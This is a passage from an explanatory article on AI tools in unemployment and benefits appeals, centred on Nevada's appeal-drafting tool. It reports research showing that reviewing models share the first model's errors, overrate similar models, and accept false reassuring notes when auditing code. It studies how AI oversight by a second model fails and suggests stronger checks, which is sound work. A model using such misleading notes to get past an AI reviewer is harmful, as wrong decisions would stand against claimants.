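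Accounts conflict on when DETR started using the tool. In May 2025, Stanfield described it as in use. A month later, CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported that it was 99.99% accurate. That September, Nevada DETR said in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that decisions took up to 75% less time. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, which was still some weeks away. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents, which makes the 99.99% figure hard to believe. DETR's director said that both faults had been fixed.

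By September 2026 DETR had begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Neal said that nobody had reviewed cases in which the state's AI systems had failed, so the public does not know how often referees sign a wrong draft. She wants an audit and plans an oversight bill for the legislative session that begins in February 2027.

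The contract with Google required the tool to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. That would allow 100 of every 1,000 drafts to be wrong, and the referees would have to catch them. The standard also relies on workers who may approve a plausible but mistaken ruling. DETR could run a stricter test by comparing the tool's drafts for old appeals with the rulings that referees wrote without seeing those drafts. According to the award entry, DETR uses referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI, so a wrong draft that a referee signs in a hurry could affect later ones.

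### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

Utah uses AI at an earlier stage, when officials first decide a claim. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a supplier's press release, describes an assistant running on Google's Gemini that questions claimants and gives officials a summary, a timeline and relevant points of law. If a state adopted both products, Google's AI would help with the first decision and then draft the ruling on appeal. Studies suggest that using another company's model for the appeal would achieve little as a precaution.

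Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

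Random guessing is a weak baseline, because exam writers include plausible wrong options that also attract people. But the reason for a shared error hardly matters to someone appealing a decision, since a second model that makes the same error will confirm the wrong decision.

The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. According to a statistical model of the data from the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

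Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The simplest form of the correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

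so a pair that was both right or both wrong on 91% of questions would score 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and allows for how much probability each model gave to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers to a prompt in 400 cases where the correct choice was known. They were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Among five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, it was 0.20. Between a leading model and one of the smaller ones, it averaged only 0.07.

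If the first model errs with probability p, the second errs with probability q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both err is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table uses this formula to estimate what a second model would add if the first got 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. It assumes the smaller model is right 66% of the time, the average in the study, and that the other two are right 92% of the time.

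| Approximate result for 1,000 decisions | Independent model | Another company's leading model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the second model disputes, of 80 | 74 | 32 | 44 |
| Errors it repeats | 6 | 48 | 36 |
| Correct decisions it disputes, of 920 | 74 | 32 | 304 |

The other company's leading model would be wrong in 60% of the cases the first model got wrong, but in only 4% of the cases the first model got right. That is a gap of 56 percentage points under the earlier definition of independence. The smaller model is much more independent and disputes more of the errors, but it makes so many mistakes of its own that a person would have to examine 348 disputed cases to find 44 errors.

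Nobody has established why leading models share so many errors. The usual explanation is that companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Hossain and colleagues tested one common training method on three small models and found that the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, so that method alone does not seem to be responsible. In an appeal, the reviewing model would also see the same file as the model that made the decision, so an employer's letter with the wrong dismissal date could mislead them both.

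Adding more models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2

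The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. The corresponding number was 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 for the models. This comparison favours the humans, because a mistake that most of the 100 people made would count as the right answer.

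### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier researchers had found that language models rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues tested whether they also overrate output from similar models. Nine models, given no answer key, marked other models' written answers to difficult questions. The models being marked also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which gave an objective measure of their accuracy.

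All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own. The pattern remained after an adjustment for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

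An AI judge can overrate another model without favouring it. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. When someone appeals an AI's decision, the reviewing model might therefore confirm an error it shares with the first model, or reject a correct argument that neither model would have produced.

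### False reassurances and false warnings

Besides evidence, a case file usually contains conclusions, such as a note that someone has confirmed a claimant's earnings. *Trusting the Tool* tested how such notes affect the verdicts of models that audit software.

The researchers collected 916 pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it. Models had to say whether a function was safe, and in most conditions they also saw notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. Anyone who read the code carefully could have seen that these false notes were wrong. The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model set-ups from four companies.

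False reassurances reduced accuracy more than false warnings did. A DeepSeek model recognised 75% of flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false reassurances about them. In a later test of seven other models, four lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false reassurances.

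When the researchers had the model compare each claim with the code in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false warnings. It had failed mainly because it did not check the claims, which resembles the weak form of automation bias in people.

Models may treat notes in a benefits file differently from notes about code, but official files contain many reassurances, such as Fujitsu's signed statements that Horizon had been operating properly. A reviewing model might accept such a statement but search hard for a payslip that a note described as missing.

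### Ways to make the review more independent

The researchers tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table gives the share of flawed functions that models recognised despite false reassurances.

| Change | Ordinary presentation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reword reassurances as claims to verify, first test | 64% | 82% |
| The same rewording, new functions | 38% | 45% |
| Audit the code before seeing the notes, then reconsider | 59% | 64% |
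| Check each claim in a separate step and show which are false, new functions | 54% | 66% |
| The same separate check, a second model | 78% | 84% |

The new wording appeared to help on the functions the researchers used to choose it, but its gain on other functions could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help. The separate check produced a clear gain for the DeepSeek model, but the smaller gain for the second model could also have been due to chance. Showing the model which claims the check had refuted worked better than removing those claims.

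Of these changes, having the model audit the code first is the most similar to hiding the first verdict from a reviewer, though the researchers hid an analysis program's notes rather than an earlier decision. This gave little protection against false reassurances, but it helped the model use true notes slightly better. Otherwise, true notes added almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

Other ways of varying the reviewer have also had little effect. In Hossain's tests, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's (0.40), and changing the prompt style made no measurable difference on the same kind of task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated grader and found that their errors still coincided. Even when instructed to avoid a suspected cause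 of one grader's mistakes, the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

The most promising change is to have the reviewer check specific claims against the original evidence. In Nevada, a separate step could compare every factual statement in the draft ruling with the transcript and show the referee any for which it found no support. The referee could also record a provisional decision at the end of the hearing, before opening the draft. DETR could then have a second referee examine the cases in which the first changed their decision after reading the draft.

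### Cases that nobody appeals

A second model that shares many of the first one's errors can still be useful if the alternative is no review. Stanfield argued for Nevada's tool on the grounds that few people know unemployment law well enough to be referees, so DETR could not clear the backlog just by hiring. A model can process the whole transcript of a five-hour hearing every time, which an overworked referee may not do.

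The code study supports using models to check claims one at a time. In the separate step, the DeepSeek model rejected only 2% of true reassurances and refuted 76% of false ones. It did much worse with warnings, rejecting 45% of true ones. An agency would therefore need to test a model separately on each kind of claim.

Models can also apply one standard to everyone. DETR's award entry claims that the tool has significantly improved consistency, but gives no figures or method. If the standard is wrong, applying it consistently means the same people lose every time. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated to one another. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the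 job, but a good applicant whom one model misjudged was less likely to get a better result from the next.

A reviewing model may be most useful on decisions that nobody appeals. Nevada's tool handles only appealed cases, but a model could read the others at little extra cost. In the Medicare figures for nursing facilities, about 98 of every 120 refusals were not appealed. Suppose that 13 of those 98 were wrong, and that a second model disagreed with the first decisions as often as the other company's leading model did in the table above. It would dispute about five of the wrong refusals and three of the correct ones. A doctor could then read eight files instead of 98 and find five errors that would otherwise have stood.

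The real numbers could be very different, since the rates come from a test on chatbot answers. But the model does not need to be very independent to be worth using here, as long as its disagreement only sends the file to a doctor. If an insurer also used the model to find approvals to withdraw, its mistakes would harm patients.

An AI model that read every Robodebt file would probably still have approved almost all of the debts if it followed the Australian department's own guidance on income averaging. If it had been required to find a record of earnings for each fortnight, it would have flagged every debt that rested on averaging alone.
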